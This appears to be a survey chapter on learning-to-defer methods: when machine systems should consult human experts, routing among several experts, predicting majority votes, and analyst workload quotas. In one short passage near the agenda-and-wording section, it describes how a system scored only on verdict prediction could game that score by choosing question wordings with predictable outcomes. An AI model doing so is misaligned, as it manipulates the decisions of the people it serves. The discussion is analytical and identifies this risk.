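Sometimes the machine and the expert need to combine what they know. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, imagine four possible diagnoses that depend on two yes-or-no facts. The machine has one fact, perhaps from the patient's vital signs, and the doctor learns the other from the patient. Each can narrow the diagnosis to two possibilities and then has to guess, so each is right half the time. No deferral rule can do better, because it has to choose between the two guesses before anyone knows which is correct. If all four diagnoses are equally common, even picking the correct guess whenever there is one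 would reach only 75%. A machine that asks the doctor for the missing fact gets every case right.

Learning to Ask has a standard predictor that uses only the case and an enriched predictor that is also given the person's input. That input can be an answer or other information, such as a test result, a written note or a statement of confidence. If the person has time for at most 10% of cases, the best rule is to ask about the 10% where the input is expected to reduce the loss most, leaving out any where it wouldn't help. One way to train the system is to build the enriched predictor first, then treat it as the "expert" in an ordinary deferral problem, so the existing consistency results still apply.

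### Advising the expert and correcting the answer

Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, study a system that picks an expert and also decides which source of information, if any, to acquire for that expert. They prove that a natural approach can pick the wrong expert however much data there is. That approach uses one score to choose the expert and another to choose the advice, with a smooth penalty for each, and multiplies the penalties.

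Their counterexample has two experts and one source of advice. The first expert's total cost is 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it. The second expert's is 0.20 either way. The right choice is the first expert without advice. But with exponential penalties, the lowest loss the method can reach for an expert with costs *u* and *v* is

$$\min_t\,\big(u\,e^{-t} + v\,e^{t}\big) = 2\sqrt{uv}.$$

That is 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second, so the method picks the second and pays twice as much as necessary. The expensive advice counts against the first expert even though the system would never buy it.

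Scoring every pairing of expert and advice as a single option restores consistency, but it can waste data when many records lack some of the advice. Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate how often one reference expert errs without advice. They then estimate how often each pairing errs when that expert is right and when that expert is wrong. Suppose the reference expert is wrong 20% of the time, and a pairing errs on 10% of the cases that expert gets right and 60% of the cases that expert gets wrong. The pairing's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. Every record includes whether the reference expert was right, so even records that lack some of the advice help with the estimate.

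The system may be able to correct an expert's answer after receiving it. In the weather example from Montreuil and colleagues' *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, suppose the outside forecast is 3 degrees too high on average, and this bias accounts for 9 of its squared error of 10. The system's own forecast has a squared error of 4, and consulting the outside forecast adds a penalty of 2. Used unchanged, the outside forecast has a total loss of 12. Removing the bias reduces that to 3, which is less than the system's own 4, so the outside forecast is worth consulting.

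The system doesn't know the bias at first, so the first few purchases look like a waste of money, but if it stops buying, it never learns the correction. The method therefore gives extra credit to experts it is still unsure about and allows for losses that come from an unfinished correction. Compared with an ideal system that knows the probabilities and the best permitted correction, its total excess cost over *T* rounds grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}\log T$, so the average excess per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the true outcome becomes known after every round and that buying an answer doesn't affect it, which are both reasonable assumptions when predicting tomorrow's temperature.

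### What the records must contain

All of these methods learn from true outcomes. For deferral, the records must also keep the true answer, *y*, separate from the expert's answer, *m*. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that for chest X-rays *y* could be the consensus of three or more radiologists, and *m* the opinion of a radiologist outside that group. Producing the label then takes more radiologists' time than producing the answer it is used to check.

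The records must also contain enough of the expert's answers, especially mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag proved a limit on how far a system trained on *n* records can fall short of the best system of its kind, and part of that limit shrinks only as the records include more of the expert's mistakes. If the expert is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 records contain only about 50 examples of cases to avoid deferring.

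A system can learn when to defer even if only some of its training records include an expert's answer. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, 5,000 photographs had labels from crowd workers and another 50,000 had only the true answer. They trained a model to predict which of the 50,000 a typical worker would get wrong. The system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the worker alone and 95.1% for a system with separately trained parts. The method still needed workers' answers to 5,000 questions of the same kind.

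The standard proofs also assume that past and future cases, and the expert's answers to them, come from the same distribution. A new scanner or a new radiologist breaks that assumption. Deferral may break it too, if a radiologist who used to see every X-ray reads differently when given only the difficult ones.

A court may have thousands of past rulings to supply values for *m*, but the values for *y* would have to come from somewhere else. If a designer takes the court's ruling as the true answer, *m* always equals *y* and the expert's error disappears from the system loss. This leaves Chow's rule with a rejection penalty of *c*, and no record could ever show that the court was wrong.

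## Benchmark tests with several experts who disagree

Most hospitals have more than one radiologist, and they differ in skill and in the price of their time. A system that can call on several experts has to choose one of them as well as decide whether to ask at all. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, suggest giving expert *j* the following cost on each case:

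$$c_j(x,y) = \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[m_j \neq y] + \beta_j.$$

Here $m_j$ is the expert's answer, $\alpha_j$ is the penalty if it is wrong and $\beta_j$ is the fee. The system estimates this cost for each expert, compares it with the expected cost of its own answer, and chooses the option with the lowest expected cost.

Suppose an error costs 100 and the program is 80% sure of its reading, so acting alone costs 20 on average. Asking a general radiologist who is right 90% of the time and charges 5 costs 15 on average, including the fee. Asking a chest specialist who is right 97% of the time and charges 15 costs 18. The general radiologist is the better choice, even though the specialist is more accurate. But if the X-ray suggests a rare disease that the general radiologist recognises only 75% of the time, asking the general radiologist costs 30, and the case should go to the specialist.

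### Testing on stored answers

Researchers usually test these systems on a data set that people have already labelled, rather than bringing in experts. The system chooses an expert for each case, and the researchers look up what that expert answered.

One such data set is CIFAR-10H, which adds human labels to the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) report in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that 2,571 crowd workers supplied about 51 labels per photograph and were right 94.9% of the time. Each worker labelled only about 200 of the 10,000 photographs, so two workers picked at random have about four in common.

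Researchers have built "experts" from these labels in several ways. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) grouped the labels into three experts and added artificial noise. Montreuil and colleagues, whose method keeps class probabilities and expert accuracy in separate outputs, drew panels of 5 to 20 workers. Each worker had labelled so few photographs that most of the panel's answers were missing and had to be estimated.

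*Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses three entirely simulated experts for a test on 100 classes of photographs. Each expert was always right on six or seven of 20 groups of classes and wrong half the time on the rest. The paper also uses smaller data sets with complete human answers. Eight people labelled every image in one of these, MiceBone, a set of images of mouse bone, and their accuracies ranged only from 84% to 86%. Choosing among people with such similar accuracies helps only if they make mistakes on different images.

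### Why adding experts can make a system worse

In 2023 Rajeev Verma, Daniel Barrejón and Eric Nalisnick extended the "defer" class of Mozannar and Sontag's loss by giving each expert a separate one. If $s_{\perp j}$ is the share that the network assigns to deferring to expert *j*, their loss is

$$-\log s_y \;-\; \sum_j \mathbf{1}[m_j=y]\,\log s_{\perp j}.$$

Mao and colleagues describe this as the only earlier work with consistent losses for several experts. They generalised it to include fees by replacing the indicator with $1-c_j$. They also bounded the shortfall when training stops early. If the network is flexible enough to represent the ideal solution and its surrogate loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its real loss is within $\sqrt{2}\,(J+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the best possible, where *J* is the number of experts, so the guarantee is about ten times looser with 20 experts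 than with one.

Adding experts can harm a trained system, though not an ideal one, which can ignore them. In the earlier X-ray example with one radiologist, the ideal shares were 0.37 for "yes" and 0.16 for "no". Suppose nine more radiologists join the first, and all ten are right 90% of the time. The ideal shares are now proportional to 0.7 for "yes", 0.3 for "no" and 0.9 for each radiologist. These numbers add up to 10, so "yes" gets 0.07 and "no" gets 0.03. The gap between them shrinks from 0.21 to 0.04, much as it does when the loss includes a query cost and there are many classes.

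Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *When More Experts Hurt* that this causes underfitting even without query costs, so remedies for the underfitting those costs cause don't fix it. They tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with simulated dog experts. Each expert was right 85% of the time on five breeds and 75% of the time on other dogs, and guessed at random on everything else. Going from 4 experts to 20 raised the system's error rate by more than five percentage points. The system classified nearly nine in ten photographs itself throughout, and its classifier had become worse.

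Their remedy, PiCCE, gives credit to only one expert on each record: of the experts who were right, the one to whom the network currently gives the highest score. The proportions then add up to at most 2, however many experts there are. These are the error rates with the cross-entropy version of each loss:

| Test | Experts | Standard loss | PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, simulated dog experts | 4 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
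| ImageNet, simulated dog experts | 20 | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| MiceBone, human annotators | 2 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| MiceBone, human annotators | 8 | 16.7% | 13.4% |

Montreuil and colleagues found a weakness in PiCCE. If two experts are both right about a case, training lowers whichever expert's score was already lower. A small early lead can then become permanent, and the system may never learn to use a specialist whom it rarely needs. In a simulation they built to expose this problem, PiCCE never picked the specialist on cases that both experts got right, while their own method picked the specialist 99.4% of the time.

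Their method also had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10H at every panel size. One older method's accuracy fell from 89% with 5 workers to 47% with 20. In another test, on CIFAR-10 with 8 to 32 simulated experts whose skills overlapped, theirs was the only method that always beat a classifier with no experts, and only by about one percentage point. When experts mostly know the same things, a badly trained system can easily lose more accuracy than it could have gained from asking them.

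A system can also neglect specialists because, as *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) points out, a few experts are often the best choice for most cases. A system trained on such data may overlook a costly specialist and do little better than one that always asks the usual expert.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a way to choose an expert without training a router. The program lists the answers it can't rule out, then uses a short assessment of each expert to pick one who can tell those answers apart. When data were scarce, this method matched or beat trained systems while using up to 91.3% fewer expert labels.

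### Experts who come, go and get tired

The tests so far assume that every expert is always available and gets no better or worse during the day. Dang and colleagues dropped both assumptions. Their system is told which experts are available for each case and either answers itself or picks one of them. It then learns only whether that choice was right, so it sometimes has to try options that look worse to find out whether they have improved. In the version they analysed, it picks at random 10% of the time by the thousandth case and 1% by the millionth.

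They proved, under some assumptions about the loss and the class of rules, that the total shortfall from the best fixed rule grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$ over *T* cases. The bound on the average shortfall therefore halves each time the number of cases grows eightfold. That is slow but useful for a system that handles thousands of cases a day. A court that rules on a few dozen similar cases a year would never have enough cases for the bound to be useful.

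Dang and colleagues also ran a variant of the method on 100,000 Reuters news stories in four categories. Each of the three simulated experts knew two categories at a time, changed specialities during the run and was sometimes unavailable. The system mostly sent stories to experts who got them right, and its loss stayed stable as the experts changed.

Montreuil and colleagues' method for correcting purchased answers also allows for changes in which experts are available. It keeps what it has learned about each expert while that expert is away. For a new expert, it starts from corrections learned from all the experts together.

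An expert's accuracy can also change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. In CIFAR-10H, Mou and colleagues found nine workers who passed the attention checks but lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions.

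Mou and colleagues built a system that takes into account how far the expert is into a session and, in one version, feedback on whether the expert got the last deferred case right. Their simulated experts followed the accuracy curves of three CIFAR-10H workers. The version with feedback was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points more accurate than a system that ignored time. When they replayed the workers' actual answers in their original order, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. They had only 200 answers from each worker, too few to tell whether the smallest gain is real.

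Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of decline, since withholding the feedback lowered performance by at most 0.4 points. Feedback mattered more when an expert departed from that pattern. But the system gets feedback only on cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired expert, it can't detect when the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring to the expert to check.

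### Experts the system has never seen

A system trained on one doctor's answers may fail when another doctor takes over. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system that can adapt to a new expert without retraining from scratch.

Planning for the average expert is the simplest approach, but a program can be right more often if it can identify which kind of expert is available. Suppose half the doctors in a region are right about a certain type of tumour 95% of the time and the other half only 55%. The average is 75%, so a program that is right 80% of the time and plans for the average doctor would never defer. If it could identify which kind of doctor was on duty, it would defer only to the first kind and be right 87.5% of the time overall.

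Tailor and colleagues give the system a few sample answers from whoever is available. One version uses them to adjust a model of a typical expert. Another passes a summary of them to the rejector along with the new case. A refinement of this second version gives more weight to sample answers on cases similar to the new one. They report that in tests on photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, their systems still performed well as the experts became more varied. They assume that new experts come from the same population as those in the training data.

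The training still requires many answers from many experts. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) reduced the requirement to as few as 20 labelled photographs per expert. Their program predicts which other photographs each expert would get right and uses those predictions to fill in the missing answers. Training on the filled-in answers soon brought the system close to the accuracy of one trained on complete answers.

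The ten experts were unusually easy to learn about, though. Each was always right on eight of the ten classes and always wrong on the other two, so one example from each class would be enough to determine that expert's accuracy. Two examples per class would be much less informative about a doctor who is right 85% of the time and makes most mistakes on blurred images.

In this research, "population" means the pool that the available expert comes from, and the system still gets one person's answer. Suppose 60% of a forum's moderators would remove a message and 40% would keep it. If the system defers to whoever is on duty, the message stays up four times in ten, whereas a majority vote of all the moderators would always remove it. A few sample answers can help the system judge the moderator on duty, but they don't give it the group's verdict. Predicting a majority vote is a different problem,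 in which the vote defines the right answer.

### How the choice of cases affects the person

These methods model accuracy as depending on the expert, the case and perhaps the time of day. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that accuracy also depends on which other cases the system defers.

Pesenti and colleagues first showed that deferral can produce a very lopsided set of cases. In a set of chest X-rays, only 3.2% of the training images belonged to the rarer class. Three deferral methods passed on about 10% of all test images, but between 38% and 48% of those in the rarer class. When the researchers removed much of one class from a hate-speech classifier's training data, that class's share of the tweets deferred by one method rose from 47% to 93%. This makes sense, because a classifier is usually less sure about things it has seldom seen.

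They then asked 226 people to sort 150 photographs of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth", without telling them whether their answers were right. One group saw equal numbers of each, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and the third saw 90% non-smooth. People classified smooth galaxies correctly 72% of the time in the balanced group, 62% when most galaxies were smooth, and 79% when few were. The pattern was similar for non-smooth galaxies, which people classified less accurately when they were common.

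Research on airport screening would suggest the opposite, since people tend to miss things they rarely see. Pesenti and colleagues think the participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer. In the lopsided groups, people who changed their answer after a longer run were more likely to be wrong. This explanation is tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis.

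The mix of cases gave the participants a bias against one class that they didn't have at the start. Deferral can therefore turn an imbalance in a program's training data into human errors, even if people were equally good at both classes beforehand. Suppose a system's estimate of a person's accuracy on smooth galaxies is 72%, and its own chance of being right is 65%. It should defer if asking the person has no drawback in itself. But if deferring fills the person's queue with smooth galaxies and their accuracy falls to 62%, deferring makes the results worse.

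The participants were paid online volunteers, not trained specialists, and the researchers set the 90% split themselves. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven, but they didn't test whether a warning helps.

### When disagreement counts as error

Simulated experts have strengths that divide neatly by class or follow a smooth curve over time. In one of Mou and colleagues' tests, a simulated moderator was equally likely to be right about every tweet at a given point in the session. Real moderators find some tweets harder than others, and different moderators often struggle with the same ones. If their mistakes coincide, a second moderator adds less than would be expected from the two accuracy figures.

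The human answers in CIFAR-10H are also a poor guide to how people would decide together. The workers labelled the photographs separately, and a typical pair labelled too few of the same ones to show even how often they agree. The dataset has no record of one worker persuading another or of a panel changing its mind after hearing evidence, both of which happen in a citizens' assembly before it votes.

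CIFAR-10H has one official label per photograph, so every other answer counts as a mistake. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) instead treats disagreement among the workers as a sign that the image is ambiguous. The difference may not matter much here, since most of the photographs show clear objects. People mainly disagree about borderline or low-quality photographs, and even those show a real object, such as a cat or dog, so there is still a correct answer.

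Other data sets have no such fact to check answers against. In the hate-speech data that Pesenti and colleagues used, three people labelled each tweet and the majority's answer counted as the ground truth. Zhang and colleagues likewise trained their system on consensus labels, which a program computed from the experts' answers and a classifier's predictions. Dang and colleagues argue that an expert's reliability can be judged only against a consistent source of truth. With majority labels, that source is the other annotators. Someone who reads the rule on hate speech differently from the other two is wrong by definition, and a system trained on those labels will learn to send that person fewer tweets.

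## Models in which a group's vote defines the right answer

Some researchers define the right answer as whatever most of a given group would vote for, which is called a consensus target. Asking everyone would then always give the right answer, so the only reason not to is the cost. The system tries to predict the majority vote from a few members' votes, or from none.

### Buying one more vote

On the Galaxy Zoo website, volunteers sort photographs of galaxies into six classes, such as elliptical or clockwise spiral. *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing* (Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz, 2012) describes a system called CrowdSynth that decided, for each galaxy, whether another volunteer's vote was worth collecting. The study used galaxies with at least 30 votes and counted a class as correct if at least 80% of the volunteers had picked it. If no class reached 80%,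 the correct answer was "undecidable".

A galaxy also has a real shape, so astronomers could check the volunteers' work. The astronomers agreed with the 80% rule's labels more than 90% of the time. According to Bit by Bit's *Galaxy Zoo*, the volunteers' combined classifications also agreed strongly with three smaller sets of classifications by professionals, after the project team corrected for biases and gave the best volunteers more weight.

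CrowdSynth used one statistical model to predict the eventual consensus and another to predict the next vote. With both, it could simulate how the voting might continue and estimate the value of collecting more votes. It had to simulate many votes ahead because, for some galaxies, even ten identical votes in a row wouldn't have changed its prediction. A system that looked only a few votes ahead would have estimated that more votes had no value.

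Kamar and colleagues replayed 44,350 real votes on 1,000 galaxies. The best version of CrowdSynth reached 95% accuracy with 23% of the votes, and with 47% it was as accurate as a system that used them all. It saved votes by not collecting more for a galaxy when they were unlikely to change its prediction. When votes were expensive, no version did better than buying none.

### A prediction that counts as votes

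CrowdSynth learned from more than 600,000 galaxies that volunteers had already classified. *Bayesian Online Learning for Consensus Prediction* (Showalter, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that can start with no past votes. It treats a classifier's prediction as a certain number of votes, then adds the real votes as they come in.

Suppose five people will vote yes or no, and the prediction counts as three yes votes and one no vote. This is a Beta(3,1) prior, a probability distribution for the share of people who would vote yes. The first person has a 3 in 4 chance of voting yes. If they do, the count becomes 4 to 1, and the next person has a 4 in 5 chance of voting yes. Updating the count after each vote in this way makes the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 yes votes proportional to 2, 6, 12, 20, 30 and 42. The probability of a yes majority, which needs at least three yes votes,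 is therefore 92/112, or 82%.

| Votes so far | Yes majority among the five | Yes majority in a very large population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 88% |
| One yes | 93% | 94% |
| One no | 50% | 69% |
| Two yes | 98% | 97% |
| One yes, one no | 71% | 81% |
| Two no | 18% | 50% |

The last column shows the majority predicted from the same counts in a population so large that the votes already cast hardly affect the total. Two no votes almost decide the outcome in a panel of five but are only weak evidence of how a large population would vote.

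The system stops collecting votes when one answer is likely enough to win. With a 95% threshold, it collects 2.9 votes on average in this example and misidentifies the majority answer about 1% of the time. If it continues until three people agree, it collects 3.6 votes on average and is never wrong.

The example also shows why CrowdSynth had to look far ahead. If the first vote is yes, the system still predicts yes. If it is no, the two outcomes are equally likely, so switching would not reduce the chance of error. The first vote therefore has no value by itself, and a system that looks only one vote ahead will never buy it. But buying one vote, and a second only if the first is no, cuts the chance of error from 18% to 11% with an average of 1.25 votes. If an error costs 100, this plan is worthwhile as long as a vote costs less than about 5.

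Showalter and colleagues set the starting count for each answer *k* with the formula

$$\alpha_k = \theta\,\tilde f_k + \phi.$$

Here $\tilde f_k$ is the classifier's probability for that answer after a correction for miscalibration, $\theta$ is the number of votes the prediction is worth, and $\phi$ is a small count added to every answer. If $\theta$ is 4, $\phi$ is close to zero and the classifier gives yes a probability of 75%, the count starts at about three votes for yes and one for no. The system adjusts $\theta$, $\phi$ and the correction as it collects votes.

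### Tests on clear and noisy photographs

Showalter and colleagues tested two versions of the method, one for a panel of known size and one that treats the panel as unlimited. On CIFAR-10H, a set of crowd-labelled photographs, they used panels of up to 50 simulated annotators, each combining the answers of several workers. The unlimited version clearly beat the comparison methods with both weak and strong classifiers. The known-size version did little better than random querying when the panel had 50 members and the classifier was weak. Showalter and colleagues suspect it did worse because it uses sampling to estimate what the unlimited version can calculate exactly.

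They also used ImageNet-16H, a set of photographs in 16 classes, each labelled by six people. The system first received 1,200 clear photographs, then 1,200 with heavy noise that was absent from the classifiers' training data. This table gives error rates before and after the switch. The last two columns use the version for a known panel size.

| Average votes per photograph | Best comparison method after the switch | Fixed starting counts | Learned starting counts |
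|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3% → 31.7% | 11.6% → 32.3% | 13.1% → 21.1% |
| 1 | 9.1% → 28.0% | 5.6% → 19.7% | 5.8% → 12.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% → 13.1% | 1.6% → 8.3% | 2.2% → 8.3% |

Learning how much to trust the classifier helped most when votes were scarce. The averages cover the whole run, and the learning system used fewer votes on clear photographs and more on noisy ones. With two votes per photograph, learning no longer made a difference after the switch.

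A consensus target can be partly random. When Showalter and colleagues used only three of the annotators, they often had to break ties at random, and no method could get its error rate below about 10%.

### When some members vote alike

Showalter and colleagues treat the members of the group as interchangeable, so their system decides how many people to ask but not which ones. On a court of five where three judges always vote together, asking any one of those three reveals the verdict, while asking the two judges outside that bloc reveals nothing about it.

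*Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to cover such patterns. Its model gives each expert a hidden score for each possible answer and learns how the experts' scores vary with one another and with the classifier's, so one radiologist's vote changes the predictions for the others. The system considers each answer the remaining experts could give, then asks the expert whose answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the majority the most. It stops asking when the estimated chance of error falls below a chosen limit.

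The test used chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled as normal or abnormal. To predict every majority correctly, the system needed an average of 2.55 votes per X-ray, compared with 3.16 for an adapted version of the earlier method. A majority of five is certain only after three matching votes, so an average below three means the system sometimes stopped while the outcome could still change. With a 1% error limit, it queried an average of 2.56 radiologists per X-ray for the first 50 of 250 X-rays and 1.57 for the last 50. Its estimated error rate was usually within one percentage point of the actual rate.

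One of the comparison methods still made errors after querying every expert. It treated the votes as evidence about the right answer, so it could choose one expert's answer over the answer two others shared. That can make sense when the right answer is independent of the votes, but it is always a mistake when the majority defines the right answer.

The same model can predict the outcome under other voting rules. A hospital might order more tests if any radiologist suspects a rare disease, or make a diagnosis only if all of them agree. Predicting a unanimous decision took more votes than predicting a majority decision.

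Kelly and colleagues warn that because the system sometimes predicts a verdict without asking anyone, people could wrongly assume that experts were involved. They say the system isn't directly suited to high-stakes decisions that require a human. Whether a predicted verdict can have the authority of a real one is a separate question.

### Ignorance and disagreement

A system may predict that half of a group will say yes because it has evidence that the group is evenly split, or because it has no information about the group. Collecting more votes gives the system more information but doesn't reduce the disagreement within the group.

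*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) used starting counts from a language model to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The task was to predict how 100 people had labelled each of 3,113 pairs of sentences. Each prediction was worth about five human labels. Collecting more labels where uncertainty from missing information was highest removed 83% more error than collecting them where total uncertainty was highest. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels worked about as well.

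Lail measured error by how far the predicted shares were from the real ones, so correctly predicting an even split counted as a success. If the target is the majority's answer, a system has to pick a winner even when the split is almost even. If 50.1% of an electorate would vote yes, the system would need several hundred thousand randomly chosen votes to be reasonably sure which side would win.

The number of votes a prediction is worth also depends on the question. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), language models labelled social media posts about US elections and matched the human majority well on clearly defined categories but less well on satire. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models generally agreed more with the majority of three human coders than with the individual coders. This may be because a majority vote removes some of the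 coders' quirks.

### When members talk before they vote

All these models treat a vote as a fixed answer that the system can collect at any time. But List (2017) notes in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* that political theorists widely accept that democratic decisions require discussion as well as voting. A vote collected before the discussion may differ from the final vote.

In the five-person example, two yes votes make a yes majority 98% likely. Suppose instead that these are early answers, and that each person's final vote has a 20% chance of differing from their early answer, independently of the others. If the starting count of three to one applies to the final votes, two early yes answers make a final yes majority about 95% likely, and five make it 99.6% likely. Asking more people can therefore make up for the chance that some will change their answers.

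Collecting more early answers helps less when people change their minds together. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a witness will persuade the whole group to vote no, and the early answers give no clue about whether this will happen. Then a yes majority can never be more than 85% likely, however many early answers the system collects. If discussion usually lowers support from 60% to 40%, collecting more early answers only makes the system more confident in the wrong verdict.

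Waters and Hans note in *A Jury of One* that a jury's first ballot is strongly related to its final verdict. First ballots might therefore help predict verdicts, but jurors may have influenced each other before voting, so answers collected before any discussion could be less reliable predictors.

People can also influence each other simply by voting in turn. Advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted this way until they switched to simultaneous votes. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change to estimate how often members followed earlier votes against their own judgment. They estimated that about half of members were willing to do so, and that members did so in 9% of the votes cast in turn. A model that treats those votes as independent opinions will be too confident.

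A richer model could include members' influence on one another. In *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus*, Adachi, Chau and colleagues (2025) assume that each member's public preferences are a weighted average of everyone's private ones. In one of their examples, an influencer gives 90% of the weight to their own preferences, while a follower gives 60% to the influencer's. On a scale of options from 0 to 1, the best choice for the two together is 0.82, but the best choice based on their public preferences is 0.38.

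Adachi and colleagues proved that, unless everyone already has the same favourite, no rule of the kind they study can always recover the group's private consensus from public preferences alone. They propose collecting public votes, which are easy to gather (by a show of hands, for example), along with a few private votes, which take more effort (such as individual interviews). The system learns the weights by comparing the two and gradually stops collecting private votes. To predict what a group will decide after talking, a system would instead have to infer public views from private ones. Adachi and colleagues say their method could be reversed.

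For a court of five judges, the system would have to learn 20 independent weights, which may be feasible with a long record of private views and final votes. For an assembly of 100 people, it would have to learn 9,900. Averaging also can't represent new evidence. If every member privately prefers yes, any weighted average of their views is also yes, so the model can't account for a witness who changes everyone's mind.

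Economists have estimated more detailed models of deliberation for bodies that meet often. Canen and Iaryczower (2024) used transcripts of FDA committee meetings in *Innovation Adoption by Committee* and found that discussion made decisions significantly more accurate. *Can Words Get in the Way?* (2018) applies a model of judges who talk before voting to US appeals courts. The data fit a range of values for the judges' preferences and information, and the model allows more than one outcome from the same starting point. A system using such a model might therefore be able to give only a range of probabilities for a verdict.

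### Questions that come up only once

The 82% in the example depends on the prediction being worth four votes. If it were worth 40, with 30 for yes and 10 for no, the first person would still have a 3 in 4 chance of saying yes. But a yes majority would be 88% likely before any vote, instead of 82%, and 70% likely after one no vote, instead of 50%. A system can learn which weight is better from hundreds of photographs, but a referendum held once gives only one result, and a yes would be consistent with either weight.

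A language model's confidence can't replace that record. In Lail's test, the model's stated confidence averaged more than 90 out of 100, although its predictions were about three times as far off as sampling error would explain. Records from other referendums may help, but only if the new question is similar enough.

Another option is to ask people how they expect others to vote. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) uses these predictions to look for the true answer to a single question with no past record, even if most people get it wrong. If an answer would get 80% of the vote were it true but gets only 60%, the result is evidence against that answer, despite its majority.

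People's predictions of each other's choices might also help a system forecast the majority. McCoy and Prelec describe a study in which about half of the students agreed to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Those who agreed expected 61% of other students to do the same, and those who refused expected 30%. Both predictions were biased towards the group's own choice, but they averaged about 46%, close to the real figure. This is only one study, and people may be worse at predicting how others will vote after a debate.

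### Agenda and wording

Even complete knowledge of everyone's preferences may not be enough to predict a verdict, because the result can depend on the order of votes. Suppose a third of an assembly ranks three plans A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the assembly votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C and then puts the winner against A, A wins. A model can predict the winner from these preferences if the order of votes is fixed in advance and everyone votes sincerely. If the chair picks the order later, the model also has to predict which order the chair will choose.

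*Information Sharing in Small Group Deliberation* describes studies in which groups tended to focus on information that members already had in common before the discussion. Whoever writes the briefing materials may therefore affect what the group discusses and decides.

A system could learn how wording and briefings affect a group's verdict if researchers gave different versions to many similar groups. But that wouldn't settle which version to use. If a group says yes to one wording and no to another, each verdict is correct by definition for its own question, so a consensus target gives no reason to prefer either wording. If the system writes the question and its designers score it only on predicting the verdict, it can raise its score by choosing the wording with the most predictable result.

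## Models of limited review capacity and queues

The examples so far apply the same penalty each time the program asks a person, which works if people always have time to spare. When their time is limited, each case the program passes on displaces or delays another, so the right penalty depends on what else needs their attention.

Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, argued that work on learning to defer overlooks limits on how many cases people can review. In their example, a program screens thousands of online purchases a day and fraud analysts can review only about 5% of them. If one analyst is better than the rest at everything, a standard deferral system sends that analyst every case. It would be better to save that person's time for the hardest cases, where the others are most likely to be wrong.

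### Quotas in fraud review

Suppose two analysts each have time for one case today, with these chances of being right:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 95% | 90% |
| Analyst B | 90% | 60% |

A system that takes the cases in order gives case 1 to A, who is 5 percentage points more accurate than B on that case. This leaves case 2 to B, who is 30 points less accurate than A on it. The expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Giving case 1 to B and case 2 to A raises it to 1.80.

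A penalty of between 5 and 30 points for using A's time would lead to the right assignment. But if case 2 hadn't come in that day, the right penalty would have been zero. A designer who sets the penalty in advance will therefore get the wrong assignment on some days.

*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) provides a data set for testing systems under such limits. It contains one million artificial bank-account applications, generated from anonymised real ones, and the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts. Some of the analysts wrongly reject older customers more often, and some rely heavily on the fraud model's score. The applications are divided into batches, with a quota for each analyst in each batch. In some of the 300 test scenarios, half the analysts are absent.

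The simplest method used only the fraud model's score. It declined the 5% of applications with the highest scores, gave the next ones to analysts at random until their quotas were full, and accepted the rest. With analysts of every type available, this did better than two methods that tried to predict which analyst would be right, possibly because the data contained too few fraud cases to learn each analyst's weaknesses. When all the analysts were of a more predictable type, optimising the whole batch usually worked better.

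DeCCaF, the method that Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) presented in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, also assigns a whole batch at once. One model estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent, and another estimates each analyst's chance of being right about it. Training gives more weight to cases where an error would be more expensive, and it needs only one analyst's answer per case. A solver then looks for the assignment that meets every quota and has the most expected correct decisions. Only the solver uses the quotas, so a bank can change them daily without retraining the models.

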